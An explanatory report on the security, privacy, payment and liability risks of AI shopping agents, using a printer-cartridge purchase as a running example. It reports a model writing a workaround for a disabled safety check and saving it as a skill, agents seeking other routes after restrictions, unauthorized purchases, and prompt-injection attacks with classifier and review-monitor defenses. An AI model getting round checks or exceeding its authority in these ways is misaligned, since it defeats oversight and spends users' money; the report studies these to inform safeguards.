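A skill can preserve unsafe behavior even when no attacker is involved. Anthropic's internal monitoring caught a near-final version of Fable 5.1 writing a workaround for a safety check that was out of service. The model then saved the workaround as a new skill.

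The danger from skills shared by strangers is better documented. *SKILLLITE* (2026) describes an attack that planted more than 800 malicious skills in ClawHub, a public registry, roughly 20% of the total there. It also cites a survey of 98,380 skills from public registries, in which researchers confirmed 157 (0.16%) as malicious. Neither figure gives a reliable rate for public skills in general, because the two cover different collections and the survey counted only skills whose harmful behavior had been confirmed.

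Many more skills refer to untrusted outside sources of instructions. A survey cited in *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) found 17,822 such skills among 142,836 published ones, or about one in eight. Whoever controls such a source can change what the skill does after the user has checked it. The documented threats include stolen login details and malicious programs. We can fairly safely infer that a shared shopping skill could divert payments in a similar way, because an agent reads it just as it reads any other skill.

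### Defenses and their costs

Training improves the model's own resistance to attacks without adding a step to a purchase. OpenAI credits training against GPT-Red for Astra's progress, and Saban's tests with different system prompts also suggest that the resistance comes from the weights. But this resistance doesn't carry over reliably from one kind of work to another. Opus 5 let through only 0.18% of attacks in Anthropic's computer-use test, yet 90.93% of attempts by a stronger attacker succeeded against it in coding tasks. That attacker had trained on the same scenarios used in the test, so the second figure is a worst case.

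A classifier, a separate model that checks pages or actions, can stop attacks that would otherwise succeed against the main model. Anthropic's strongest safeguards, called auto mode, inspect incoming content and block potentially dangerous actions. As the table shows, they reduced successful browser attacks on all three models to zero.

However, checking every page creates false alarms. Chen and colleagues trained a small detector that wrongly flagged 5.8% of clean pages when it read their accessibility trees. Its published accuracy implies that it missed about 8% of attacked pages. In the same role, GPT-6 Astra missed about 4% of attacked pages but wrongly flagged 13.8% of clean ones. If a cartridge order involves eight pages, all clean, and the errors are independent, the small detector would interrupt about 38% of such orders and Astra about 70%. Ordinary shopping pages might set off fewer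 alarms, because the clean pages in the test were copies of pages that had contained injections.

The small detector does much better on HTML, raising false alarms on 1.4% of pages and missing about 2% of attacks. It costs about $0.18 per 1,000 pages, compared with $19 to $181 for the leading general models. But its training pages came from the same collection as the test pages, so it may do worse on new kinds of attack.

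Evidence suggests that a model can usefully check pages for attacks, even ones it would fall for itself. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection, the same model had flagged the page when Chen and colleagues asked it only to look for attacks. When models focus on a task, they seem to miss attacks they can otherwise recognize, as they did on the scam sites.

A reminder can help for the same reason. Wu and colleagues added one sentence to the user's request, warning that some websites might be scams and asking the agent to check before paying or sharing details. Across three models, this reduced the deception rate by 24 percentage points. It also reduced task completion on legitimate sites by three points, a small loss for most purchases. Telling the agents that the payments were real and irreversible made almost no difference. A user could put a similar warning in a skill, although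 the researchers tested it only in the request.

A safeguard against one danger can also make another more likely. When Fable 5.1's classifiers for cybersecurity or biology block a request, an older Claude model answers instead. In Anthropic's browser test without injection safeguards, 21 of the 29 successful attacks came through these older models.

Classifiers and reminders still leave hostile text in the model's input, so another approach is to limit what that text can do. For example, one model could plan the purchase from the user's request alone, while another reads the pages and passes back only facts such as the price. A hostile review could then give a false price but couldn't add a payment to the plan. Chen and colleagues list several designs of this general kind but don't measure their effects. These designs would probably make the agent less flexible, because an agent that can't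 take new steps from a page will struggle when the shop adds a delivery question to its checkout. A demonstration could help by supplying most of the plan before the agent opens any page.

The software could also restrict which sites the agent may visit. Blocking known bad sites offers incomplete protection. Wu and colleagues cite research in which Google Safe Browsing flagged fewer than one in five phishing sites, after an average delay of four and a half days. Allowing only approved sites is much stricter, and would have kept an agent away from the fake ALDI store. It also ensures that the web address is checked, which agents don't seem to do themselves, since hiding the address barely changed how often they fell for scams.

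For the cartridge skill, the list could contain only the shop's address and the payment page it uses. This would not protect against a hostile review or a pre-ticked box on the approved site. It would also stop the agent from buying elsewhere when the shop runs out, so the user would have to approve each new seller.

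## What do the recording and the logins expose?

An agent can expose private data even if it visits only approved sites and no page is hostile. Recording a demonstration captures whatever is on the user's screen, and an agent that shops for someone usually needs access to a logged-in account.

### What a recording captures

If the user records the cartridge purchase at work, the skill needs little more than the shop's name and the steps for buying, but the recording also shows the user's name, the delivery address, the last digits of each saved card and perhaps earlier orders. If a colleague's message about a medical appointment pops up for four seconds, a recorder that saves 30 frames per second, as ShowUI-Aloha's does, captures it in 120 frames. A microphone left on for narration can also pick up other people in the room.

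Passwords are easy to record by accident. A login form shows dots, but a keystroke log can contain the actual characters unless the recorder or the operating system blocks them. Leaving out the whole keyboard log would avoid this, but doing so in *Work2Skill* made the skills less useful. Skipping only the password fields would be better. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic mentions such a filter in its guide.

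| | OpenAI: Record & Replay | Anthropic: Record a skill |
|---|---|---|
| What it records | Actions and the window content "needed to learn the workflow" | Everything on the screen, clicks, typing and, unless muted, voice |
| When it stops | When the user stops it | When the user stops it, or after about ten minutes |
| What the company keeps | Not stated in the guide | Screenshots, but not the video or audio |
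| What users should hide | Secrets and sensitive data | Passwords, secrets, sensitive information and private conversations |

Anthropic's policy is not to keep video or audio, which limits what a later leak could expose, but the saved screenshots may still show an address or a message. The user can view the screenshots in the task where Claude drafted the skill and remove them by deleting that task. The saved skill has its own entry in the app, so the user should also check its text for private details, especially before sharing it.

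When Anthropic's time limit on a recording runs out, the app sends Claude everything it has captured, just as if the user had clicked "Done". Someone who forgot the recording was running and opened their bank account would send that too, unless they noticed the countdown and discarded the recording.

OpenAI recommends using "realistic inputs" without sensitive data, which is easier to do with a test account than with a real customer's file. But a user can't predict every message that will appear on screen, and the people who sent those messages haven't agreed to the recording.

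### Recording employees to train models

A company training a model needs far more recordings than one user can make. Paying annotators is expensive, as AgentNet showed, but a large employer already has thousands of people doing real work on computers it owns.

In April 2026 Meta began installing software called the Model Capability Initiative on the computers of its US employees. It captured mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and occasional snapshots of the screen, according to Khaleej Times' *Meta to start capturing employee mouse movements, keystrokes for AI training data* (2026). Meta wanted its models to get better at tasks like choosing from dropdown menus. A spokesperson said the company wouldn't use the data to assess performance and had safeguards for "sensitive content", but didn't say which data it excluded.

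When employees asked whether they could refuse, Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, replied, "No there is no opt out on your work provided laptop," as quoted in Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data*. Bosworth also confirmed that the software could run on Gmail, and suggested that worried employees avoid checking personal email at work. That would protect employees' personal inboxes, but not the people who write to them about work.

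The last problem extended beyond the US employees Meta focused on. Paul and Sterling of Reuters reported in May that MCI drew on more than 200 apps and websites, and would capture emails and direct messages that colleagues abroad sent to US staff. Meta had told its non-US employees about this, but they could avoid it only by not writing to US colleagues. Meta also said it couldn't find or delete one person's records because it had separated the data from information identifying employees. But this separation doesn't remove names written in the messages.

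Kleanthi Sardeli, a lawyer at the privacy group noyb, told Reuters that employees' chats had been collected for work and that putting them into an AI model was incompatible with that purpose. Such incompatibility matters under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Meta told its Irish regulator that neither EU employees' data nor recorded screen content was part of the tool's "primary purpose".

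Behavior cloning needs data on both how people use computers and what is on their screens, so Meta's distinction between the two is hard to maintain. A model might learn to open a menu from examples with most of the text blurred, but it can't learn which option to choose without some of the content that guided the choice.

Better privacy protection, even removing every name from the data, also wouldn't address employees' objections to training their possible replacements. In Tech Policy Press' *Meta's Worker Surveillance Tests EU Rules on AI and Labor*, Li Andersson, a Finnish member of the European Parliament, argues that privacy is an inadequate basis for regulating this practice, because Meta is pooling the labor of many workers rather than studying individuals.

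In June, Meta let employees pause the software for up to 30 minutes at a time and request full exemptions, but its memo gave no criteria for approving the requests, according to The Next Web's *Meta will let employees stop being tracked*. A pause only helps when employees expect private information to appear on screen, such as a tax document, so the software could still record an unexpected message from a sick colleague.

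Meta then discovered that it had exposed the data inside the company. WIRED's *Meta Exposed Data Internally From Its Controversial Employee-Tracking Program* reports that an internal security notice described 45,000 database tables of employee data, and that documents listed private conversations and performance data among the contents. Meta said it had no indication that employees had improperly accessed any of it. It suspended MCI, which was still suspended in September. By then, more than 1,800 employees had signed a petition against the program. Meta indicated that participation would be optional if MCI returned, but hadn't said whether it had trained any models on the data, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026).

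### Recording contractors

Contractors may find it even harder to refuse, because monitoring can be a condition of getting work. On October 27, 2026, noyb filed five GDPR complaints over Outlier, a platform where freelancers help train AI systems for Scale AI. *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the complaints challenge the platform's tracking and biometric checks. Scale AI rejected the allegations and said that it discloses its practices and that contributors agree to them. But that agreement means less if a freelancer who refuses can't get the work. Regulators hadn't found any wrongdoing by early November.

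A breach at Mercor, which recruits contractors to produce AI training data, shows what can later happen to such records. Mercor reported in its *Notice of Data Breach* (2026) that malicious code in LiteLLM, a software tool it used, let an intruder enter some of its systems between March 24 and 30 and download personal information. Mercor offered those affected two years of free credit monitoring and said it had strengthened its security.

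Contractors allege that the data stolen from Mercor included screenshots of their own devices, taken by monitoring software called Insightful, according to Hausfeld's *Mercor Data Breach*. Hausfeld is one of the law firms suing Mercor. The company's sample notice leaves the types of stolen data blank, so it doesn't confirm or refute the allegation. Plaintiffs also allege that Mercor shared monitoring data with its clients, according to PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach*. These allegations don't show that anyone used the screenshots to train computer-use agents, but a company that collects screenshots for training would face the same risk of theft for as long as it kept them.

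### How an agent stays logged in

After a user logs in, a website gives the browser a session cookie, a small piece of data that usually contains a long random value. The browser sends the cookie back with each request, and the site treats the request as coming from that user, who doesn't have to enter the password on every page. An agent working in that browser can therefore shop without knowing the password.

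A thief who copies a user's session cookie into another browser can often use the account until the session ends without entering the password or a code sent to the user's phone, because the site made those checks before it issued the cookie. Some sites tie a cookie to one device or ask for the password again before a sensitive change, but many sessions have weaker protection.

This made stored logins a central security problem for the rabbit r1, whose first agent worked in browsers on the company's servers. rabbit published the main steps of its design:

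1. The user clicks "Connect Account", and rabbit opens a login container, an isolated temporary environment on its servers.
2. The user logs in to the website there, and rabbit extracts the session cookie.
3. Piiano, an outside company, stores the cookie in a secure vault. rabbit keeps only a token, here a random string that stands in for the cookie.
4. rabbit destroys the login container.

Teach mode used the same vault. When a user recorded or replayed a lesson, rabbit retrieved the cookies from Piiano and restored them to its cloud browser.

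Destroying the container before another customer uses it prevents an attacker from leaving a program there to record that customer's password. The vault protects against a leak of rabbit's database, which would give the attacker only random strings. But rabbit's service had to be able to turn those strings back into cookies, so an attacker who took over the right part of it might have been able to do the same.

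rabbit later hired the security company Obscurity Labs to test its systems. The testers found no way to reach the cookies through the connection between rabbit's system and the vault, according to 404 Media's *Rabbit Says Breach 'Not Caused by a Breach'*. They didn't test the vault itself because rabbit couldn't authorize an attack on another company's system. rabbit also emphasized that the stored login tokens didn't contain usernames or passwords. That protects users who reuse a password elsewhere, but a thief with a working cookie wouldn't need the password for that site.

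### The keys in rabbit's code

The best-known security failure at rabbit involved a different kind of secret, API keys, which work like passwords between programs. Rabbitude, a group that reverse-engineered the r1, reported in *rabbit data breach* that it had gained access to the company's code on May 16, 2024. The code contained keys for several outside services. The most powerful was for ElevenLabs, which turned the r1's written answers into speech. Rabbitude said anyone with this key could read every response an r1 had ever given, change the devices' voices and make all of them unusable.

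The group proved that it had working keys by emailing journalists from rabbit's internal addresses, as 404 Media reported in *Researchers Prove Rabbit AI Breach By Sending Email to Us as Admin*. Rabbit (2024) responded that an employee had leaked the code, and that it began replacing the keys as soon as it learned of the group's claim on June 25. It dismissed the employee, moved its keys into a dedicated storage service and commissioned an outside audit. It concluded from its logs that the only abuse had been sending emails.

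Rabbit and Rabbitude disagreed about how serious this was. Rabbit said that no customer data had been exposed and that someone with the ElevenLabs key could disrupt the voice service but not permanently disable an r1. It acknowledged that the key gave access to past responses in bulk, but said these didn't show who had asked or what they had asked. That protects users much less when the response itself contains a name and address. A Rabbitude member told 404 Media that the claim about customer data was true only "by its most pedantic definition", because the group could have taken data and chose not to.

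Rabbitude and rabbit also disagreed about what rabbit knew. Rabbitude said the company had known about the leaked keys and ignored the problem. Rabbit said it was already moving keys out of its code before June 25. That means it knew the keys were stored unsafely, but it doesn't show that rabbit knew outsiders had them.

The incident shows that a company can protect its stored cookies carefully and still expose what its assistant tells people. It isn't evidence that anyone could have taken over users' shopping accounts, because neither side listed a key to the Piiano vault.

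### Local agents and delegated access

An agent like rabbit's DLAM operates the user's own computer, so the cookies can stay in the local browser and the company doesn't need a central store of logins, which would attract thieves. But the agent may be able to reach every account logged in on that computer, including email and banking. A separate browser profile, logged in only to the cartridge shop, would reduce this risk.

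Some data leaves the computer even when the agent runs locally. According to rabbit's *privacy policy* (2026), updated on November 4, prompts and file contents pass through the company's servers to the AI model's provider. If rabbit chooses the model, the provider may train on this content, and some providers offer no way to opt out. By default, rabbit doesn't permanently keep screenshots, but it collects records of the agent's clicks and typing for audits and debugging. It also tells users to close or hide sensitive windows before the agent uses the screen. Users have to do this before every such task, not just once as with a recording.

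A shop can offer delegated access, usually through a standard called OAuth, so that users don't have to share their whole login with the agent. The user logs in on the shop's own page and approves a list of permissions. The shop then gives the agent an access token, a credential that works only for those permissions. The user can cancel it without changing their password. In its account of the r1's design, rabbit called OAuth "battle-tested" but said that authorization for agents hadn't fully matured.

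Delegated access depends on the shop building it and offering narrow enough permissions. A thief who stole a token with general permission to place orders could still spend the user's money. For the cartridge, the shop could instead let the agent read prices and fill the cart, but not check out or change the address. A thief with that token could add items to the cart but couldn't buy them.

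## Which safeguards can stop a wrong purchase or payment?

Letting an agent fill a cart but not check out prevents wrong orders, but it also prevents correct ones. A user who wants the agent to buy the cartridge has to let it pay and rely on other safeguards. Limits in the skill, a check of the order and a request for approval apply before the payment. A spending cap or a signed mandate applies when the money moves, and cancellation comes afterward.

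### Limits in the skill and a check of the order

The limits in the edited cartridge skill can stop the model from placing a $140 order, buying a refilled cartridge or signing up for an unwanted monthly delivery. But they don't cover preferences the user forgot to write down, and nothing outside the model enforces them.

Recent models seem to follow explicit limits fairly well. OpenAI tested its personal agents, Dots, on 49 tasks in which the scope or permissions changed partway through. The agents adapted correctly in 45, including all 17 where permissions changed explicitly.

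Unstated limits were harder for the agents to follow. In another test, they had to work out the limits of each task from business records, earlier decisions and common sense. Moderate violations, such as carrying information from one task into another, occurred in 8.6% of runs with five other tasks between the first and the last, and in 19.7% of runs with ten. None of the violations was severe, but the result is a reason to put the price limit in the skill, which the agent reads before every order, because the agent can more easily lose track of a limit that the user mentioned once, several tasks ago.

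On the review page, the agent compares the item, quantity, address, card and total with the request. This check can catch an extra cartridge in the cart, an old address or a fee added at the last step. But if the model misread the request when it filled the cart, it may make the same mistake during the check.

A separate model may catch mistakes that the first one missed. OpenAI's Auto-review examines certain actions before the agent carries them out, blocks any it judges unsafe, and tells the agent not to try anything similar. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that, on computer-use tasks the company selected to provoke bad behavior, Auto-review reduced the failure rate of the weaker model, GPT-5.6 Sol, by about four fifths, from 22.0% to 4.3%. It reduced the failure rate of the stronger model, GPT-6 Astra, by only a quarter, from 2.4% to 1.8%.

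OpenAI also tested Auto-review on deliberately difficult cases for Dots, including some where the agent spent money without enough approval. Auto-review did slightly worse when it was unclear whether the user had authorized the action. A request for "another black K210" is unclear in this way when the price has risen to $140.

### How often agents ask before paying

A confirmation step gives the final decision to the user. It can catch any error visible in the confirmation request, including a wrong item, a high price or an order the user never wanted. It fails if the agent doesn't ask, or if the user approves without noticing the problem.

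Developers have to choose which steps need approval. Operator, the agent that bought the eggs, had instructions to ask before the final step of any task with outside effects, such as submitting a purchase, but not before adding items to a cart. The security researcher Johann Rehberger obtained these instructions, and Willison (2025) quoted them.

A month earlier, OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) reported that Operator asked for confirmation in 92% of the cases that needed it, across 607 tasks covering 20 categories of risky action. The company estimated that confirmations reduced the risk from the model's mistakes by about 90%. If Operator asked at the same rate in the test behind that estimate, users would have had to catch about 98% of the mistakes it asked them about (0.90/0.92), which seems optimistic.

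Operator also paused on sensitive sites, such as email, when the user became inactive or left the page. It was supposed to refuse banking transactions and other high-risk tasks, and did so 94% of the time in a test.

Later system cards report how often OpenAI's models asked before payments in particular.

| Date | Agent or model | Asked before financial transactions | Asked before risky actions in general |
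|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Operator | – | 92% |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | 100% | 91% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 98% | 93% |

The 2025 figures for ChatGPT agent come from OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), which warns that the 91% is an underestimate because of flaws in the test. The latest row is from OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). The tests may have changed between releases, so the small differences mean little. Since mid-2025, the models have requested confirmation before nearly every payment in these tests. But at a 98% confirmation rate, an agent that makes 50 purchases a year for someone could still make about one without confirmation.

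In September 2026, OpenAI published results from a harder test, which used realistic workplace software with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking resources and complex permissions. The models did the tasks with and without the confirmation policy, which is written instructions for when the model should pause for approval. Users get the policy by default.

| Model | Unauthorized transactions without the policy | With the policy |
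|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 33.5% | 5.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 24.6% | 4.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 38.0% | 7.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 6.8% | 4.3% |

The policy reduced Sol's rate by about 80% and Astra's by 37%. With the policy, Astra was hardly better than Terra, a cheaper model from the previous generation. Rates on ordinary purchases should be much lower, because OpenAI built these tasks to cause mistakes. Still, the results show why Sol's 98% in the July test can be misleading. A model that reliably asks when it recognizes that a purchase needs approval may still fail to ask when it mistakes an ambiguous instruction for approval.

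### Do users read what they approve?

These figures measure only how often the agent asks for confirmation. The user still has to notice the error, so the share of wrong purchases stopped is the probability that the agent asks multiplied by the probability that the user then notices. If the agent asks 98% of the time and the user notices half of the errors, confirmation stops 49% of wrong purchases. Having the agent always ask would raise that to 50%, while having the user notice 80% of the errors would raise it to about 78%.

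It is hard to find good public figures on how often shoppers approve without reading. The investor who received 72 eggs had checked out the cart himself. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, people who watched an agent became less aware of the manipulative designs on the page. Both suggest r can be well below 100%, but neither gives a rate for ordinary purchases.

Frequent requests probably lower r, since people pay less attention to a message they see all the time. They also take up the user's time. The cartridge purchase has ten actions, so if the agent asked before each one and the user took 30 seconds to answer, the requests would take five minutes, which is probably long enough for the user to buy the cartridge without the agent.

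A single request at the end is much easier to justify. If the user values their time at $20 an hour, a 30-second request costs about 17 cents. In the earlier example, the expected loss on a $200 purchase was $1.23, so a request that prevented half of it would save about 61 cents. The $15 cost of reversing an error is the same at any price, so the request saves about 11 cents plus 0.25% of the price. The request is therefore worth the time for purchases above roughly $22. Below that, a spending cap may be the better safeguard.

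W3C, which develops web standards, also tries to avoid needless prompts on ordinary websites. It says its guidance on legal and financial errors isn't meant to require confirmation for every save command, and it recommends letting users reverse their actions.

When an agent asks the user a question, the delay before the user answers can be a bigger problem than the time spent reading it. If the agent asks at noon and the user answers in the evening, the item may have sold out. OpenAI tells developers that GPT-6 Astra is more likely to ask a question when the answer could materially change the result, and that it may stop when the user expected it to continue.

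In *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, Wagman (2026) argues that users shouldn't have to approve every purchase indefinitely. She writes that an agent that always needs approval is only a faster checkout button. She expects users to approve the instruction instead of each transaction. That would remove the delay, but also the user's last chance to see that the cartridge costs $140. A reasonable compromise is for the agent to ask only when something differs from the last order or exceeds a limit, and to put that detail at the top of the request.

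### Spending caps and card tokens

A bank or card service can issue a single-use card number, which works for one purchase and often has a maximum amount. If the user sets a $50 limit, the bank will decline a $140 charge even if the agent has ignored the skill and skipped the confirmation step.

A $50 limit on each purchase would let two $42 orders through, while a single-use number or a $50 limit on total spending would stop the second. But a cap doesn't stop mistakes that fall within the limit, such as buying a refilled cartridge for $38, sending an order to the old office or paying $40 to a fake shop. It also doesn't stop purchases the user never asked for if they are small enough. A $50 cap would have allowed Operator's $31.43 egg order.

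The capped card must also be the only card the agent can use. The cartridge skill includes an instruction to choose the saved card, so the shop account should have no others. Otherwise, the agent may try another card if a payment is declined. In low-stakes workplace tests, OpenAI found that after a warning or restriction, GPT-5.6 Sol looked for another way to finish the task in 64% of runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in 19%. OpenAI's examples are access errors and content restrictions, not declined cards, but an agent could respond to a declined card in the same way.

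A payment token replaces the real card number. The issuer can tie it to one agent or one shop, so a thief who copies it can't easily spend it elsewhere. This protects against theft but doesn't improve the agent's choices.

### Visa's scheme and OpenAI's checkout and wallet

On June 10, 2026, Visa announced that it would put these controls behind purchases in ChatGPT. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI plugs Visa into ChatGPT so AI agents can shop and pay*, each agent gets a token tied to it, and Visa identifies the agent and authorizes payments in real time. Visa says users can set spending limits, restrict merchant types and require approvals. A merchant restriction could stop an agent that buys office supplies from booking a hotel. But a card network usually receives the merchant and the amount, not the items, so it couldn't distinguish a K210 from another cartridge at the same price.

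The scheme's main advantage is its reach. Fortune (2026) reported that it could potentially work at any merchant that accepts Visa, while the company's earlier attempts covered one retailer or a small group of enrolled merchants. However, Global News reported that agents could pay only merchants OpenAI had approved. Customers would also have to approve each transaction during the test phase. The scheme had no launch date when Visa announced it.

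OpenAI's own first attempt depended much more on merchants. Fortune (2025) reported that Instant Checkout started in September 2025 with Etsy sellers, and that more than a million Shopify merchants were due to follow. The feature used a protocol that OpenAI developed with the payment company Stripe. A shop that joined could receive a structured order instead of clicks on its pages, which should avoid many errors caused by misreading a screen. OpenAI shelved the feature in 2026, according to Wagman.

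ChatGPT Wallet, which followed in November, instead requires the user to approve every purchase and complete a security check. This is a stronger safeguard than a confirmation policy because the payment can't go through if the model fails to request confirmation. However, it still depends on the user reading the order, and it prevents purchases when the user is unavailable to approve them.

### Google's Agent Payments Protocol

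The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is meant to let shops and payment companies check what the user authorized, even if the user is absent. When Google launched it in 2025, more than 60 companies supported it, including Mastercard, American Express and PayPal, according to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*.

The protocol relies on digital signatures. A signer uses a private key to compute a code for a document, and anyone with the matching public key can check the code. If someone changes the document afterward, the check fails.

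The current specification, version 0.2 of AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol*, has two kinds of mandate. A Checkout Mandate shows the shop that the agent may buy this order, and a Payment Mandate shows the payment companies that it may pay for it. If the user is present, the cartridge purchase works as follows:

1. The agent fills the cart, and the shop returns a signed record of the order, with the cartridge and its price.
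2. The agent prepares both mandates. Each contains a hash of the shop's record, a short code that changes if anything in the record changes.
3. A "trusted surface", such as a screen in a payment app, shows the order to the user, who approves and signs.
4. The agent sends the Payment Mandate to the credential provider, the company that holds the user's card details. The provider checks it and returns a credential for this payment.
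5. The agent sends the credential and the Checkout Mandate to the shop. The shop checks that the order is the one it signed, and its payment processor checks that the credential covers this order.
6. The shop and the processor return receipts that record whether they accepted or rejected the purchase.

The trusted surface must run on ordinary code, not a language model, so the agent can't change what the user sees there. The companies must also check the mandates with ordinary code. In some cases they can accept an approved agent provider's signature instead of the user's, but the evidence is then only as reliable as the provider's records.

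For a purchase made later, the user signs what the specification calls "open" mandates, which set limits instead of specifying an exact order. For example, the user might authorize one black K210 from a particular shop for at most $45. The open mandates include the agent's public key so that another agent can't use them. They should expire as soon as practical. Once the agent finds a suitable order, it signs the final, or "closed", mandates with its own key.

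| | User present | User absent |
|---|---|---|
| What the user approves | The exact order and payment | Limits on a future order and payment |
| Who signs the final mandates | The user | The agent |
| What the companies check | The approval covers this order | The approved limits cover this agent and this order |

Worldline, a payment company, gives the example of a shopper who wants limited-edition sneakers as soon as they go on sale, if they cost less than €250. A confirmation request might arrive too late, while signed limits let the agent buy immediately. Worldline uses the terms of AP2's first version, in which the user signed an Intent Mandate in advance. When the user was present, the user and the shop both signed a Cart Mandate, according to PayPal's description of that version. The first specification focused on card payments with the user present, according to AP2's roadmap.

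Mandates can stop orders that exceed the price limit, changed after approval or come from the wrong agent. They also help prevent duplicate orders, because an agent can't use the same open mandate for another order unless it has received a rejection for the first. A signed receipt would have made Muse's double hotel booking much easier to avoid.

The protocol adds less when the user is present. According to its specification, an ordinary checkout, in which the user deals directly with the shop, can often replace the whole procedure.

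### Authorized but wrong

AP2's documentation describes the problem of how a merchant can be sure that an agent's request reflects what the user really wanted, without errors or hallucinations. A signature can't fully solve it. Wagman distinguishes authorization to spend from authorization to judge, and gives the example of an agent that plans a family vacation within a $5,000 budget. It books nonrefundable flights for the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach. The user authorized every payment and every company delivered what the agent ordered, but the trip is useless.

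The same thing can happen with the cartridge. If the signed limits are "K210, at most $45", a refilled K210 for $38 passes every check. The user could add a condition that rules out refills, and AP2 lets developers define new kinds of limit, but ordinary code must be able to test each one. It can check a price or a product number, and perhaps a hotel's distance from the beach, but not whether a hotel is pleasant. Wagman also points out that a signature doesn't prove that the agent was free of outside incentives.

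Even so, a limit reduces how much a bad decision can cost. The cartridge mandate puts at most $45 at risk, while the vacation mandate risks $5,000. Some of Wagman's examples would also fit into a stricter mandate, and she suggests a rule against buying anything nonrefundable without asking.

Records help when the user and the companies disagree about what happened. In Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026), Aashis Luitel describes a user who asks an agent to find a shirt for under $30 but not to buy it. The agent orders one anyway. The shop's records show a valid order, the AI company's show the instruction not to buy, and the payment service's show the charge. All three may be accurate, but nothing links the charge to the instruction. The shop may have relied on an access token that the user approved weeks earlier for purchases in general.

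Luitel proposes that the AI company turn each request into limits that other companies can enforce. For the shirt, the agent could search for up to 15 minutes, but it couldn't buy anything or pass spending power to another agent. The user would approve these limits before the agent started. A shop that checked them would refuse the order. If the shirt arrived anyway, the records could show whether the AI company had translated the request wrongly or the agent had ignored the limits.

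Mandates are far more useful against purchases the user never authorized than against poor choices within the user's limits. They work better for buying a cartridge with a known product number than for booking a vacation. AP2 doesn't specify how long companies must keep the records or how to use them to settle disputes.

### Cancellation afterward

If every earlier safeguard fails, the user may still be able to cancel. Canceling works for a wrong item, address or quantity if the shop hasn't shipped the order, and for a duplicate if someone notices it. It doesn't recover money from a fake shop or a nonrefundable booking.

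The user has to find out about a wrong purchase or payment quickly, and the agent's own report may be wrong. A payment alert from the bank, like the one Fowler got about the eggs, doesn't depend on the model. The cartridge skill could also have the agent open the order history after each purchase and report what it finds. The agent should ask before canceling anything, because canceling the wrong order is another consequential action.

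Help after the purchase varies by payment method. PayPal promised package tracking and dispute resolution when it announced that its wallet would work in ChatGPT, according to City AM's *PayPal teams up with OpenAI to enable payments in ChatGPT*. Wagman notes that with ChatGPT Wallet, the shop remains responsible for delivery and returns, although card protections still apply.

Replacing a payment card may not stop an unwanted subscription, because automatic updater services can pass the new card details to merchants, as CUNA Strategic Services' *Operational Control in a World of Automatic Card Updaters* explains. A user who discovers monthly cartridge deliveries should therefore cancel with the shop as well.

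### Buying from a shop that supports no protocol

Many agents will use ordinary websites, where the shop can't tell an agent's order from a person's. Most of the safeguards still work there, but with some gaps.

| Safeguard | Does it work on an ordinary website? | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Limits in the skill | Yes | Only the model applies them |
| Check of the order | Yes | The page may hide a fee, or the model may misread it |
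| Confirmation step | Yes | The agent has to recognize which click places the order |
| Capped or single-use card | Yes, if the shop accepts it | The bank doesn't check the item or the address |
| Signed mandate | No | The shop doesn't sign the order or check the limits |
| Cancellation | Sometimes | It depends on the shop's rules and on someone noticing in time |

A confirmation step is a weaker safeguard in these agents than in a payment app, because the agent won't ask for approval if it doesn't recognize that a "Buy now" button places the order. The developer could require approval for every click on a page with payment details, but users may ignore the requests if they get too many.

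A card limit works even if the button isn't recognized, because the payment still has to go through the bank. For the cartridge order, the user could keep a single capped card in the shop account, turn on payment alerts and have the agent ask before the final click. The agent could still buy a refilled cartridge or send the right one to the old office, but the purchase couldn't cost more than the cap.

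Many form submissions involve no payment, so a card limit can't stop them. If the agent is about to file a tax return with a wrong figure, only the skill's instructions, the form check and the confirmation step can stop it.

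## Who bears the loss when the model gets it wrong?

If an agent buys the wrong cartridge and the shop won't cancel the order, the user can try to recover the money from the shop, the bank or card issuer, or the company that provides the agent. In the United States, all three claims can fail. US payment law mainly protects people from thieves, and a user who gives an agent their login or card may have authorized whatever it buys. No US court appears to have decided how these rules apply to an AI agent's mistaken purchase.

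### When is a payment "unauthorized"?

The Electronic Fund Transfer Act (EFTA) of 1978 covers debit cards and electronic transfers from bank accounts. According to the Consumer Bankers Association's *Agentic AI Payments* (2026), a white paper from a trade group for retail banks, the Act limits a customer's liability for unauthorized transfers to $50 if they report the problem within two days of discovering it. The limit rises to $500 if they report it later but within 60 days, and after that there is no limit. If the customer and the bank disagree, the bank has to prove that the customer authorized the transfer.

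Regulation E, which implements the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, defines an unauthorized transfer as one "initiated by a person other than the consumer without actual authority" and from which the consumer gets no benefit. But the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2021) notes that the definition excludes transfers by anyone to whom the consumer "furnished" an access device. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act* defines an access device as any "card, code, or other means of access" to the account. That should include a bank password or a saved debit card.

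Under the regulation's official interpretation, if a customer gives a relative or coworker access and that person spends more than agreed, the customer is fully liable until they tell the bank to stop that person's transfers. The interpretation doesn't mention AI agents (송, 2026, *씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임…JP모건·PNC 이어 약관 고쳤다*).

A purchase that an agent makes by mistake is probably an authorized payment under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act (EFTA), which would leave the user with the loss. A court could treat the agent as a tool, as the Ninth Circuit did for computer access in Amazon v. Perplexity, which would mean that the user made the payment. Or it could decide that the user furnished the card to the agent's provider. The payment would then probably not count as unauthorized, because EFTA excludes transfers made by someone to whom the user furnished the card.

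The user has a much stronger claim if a thief steals the login from the agent, because the user never gave the thief access. Regulation E treats transfers as unauthorized if someone obtained the access device through fraud or robbery.

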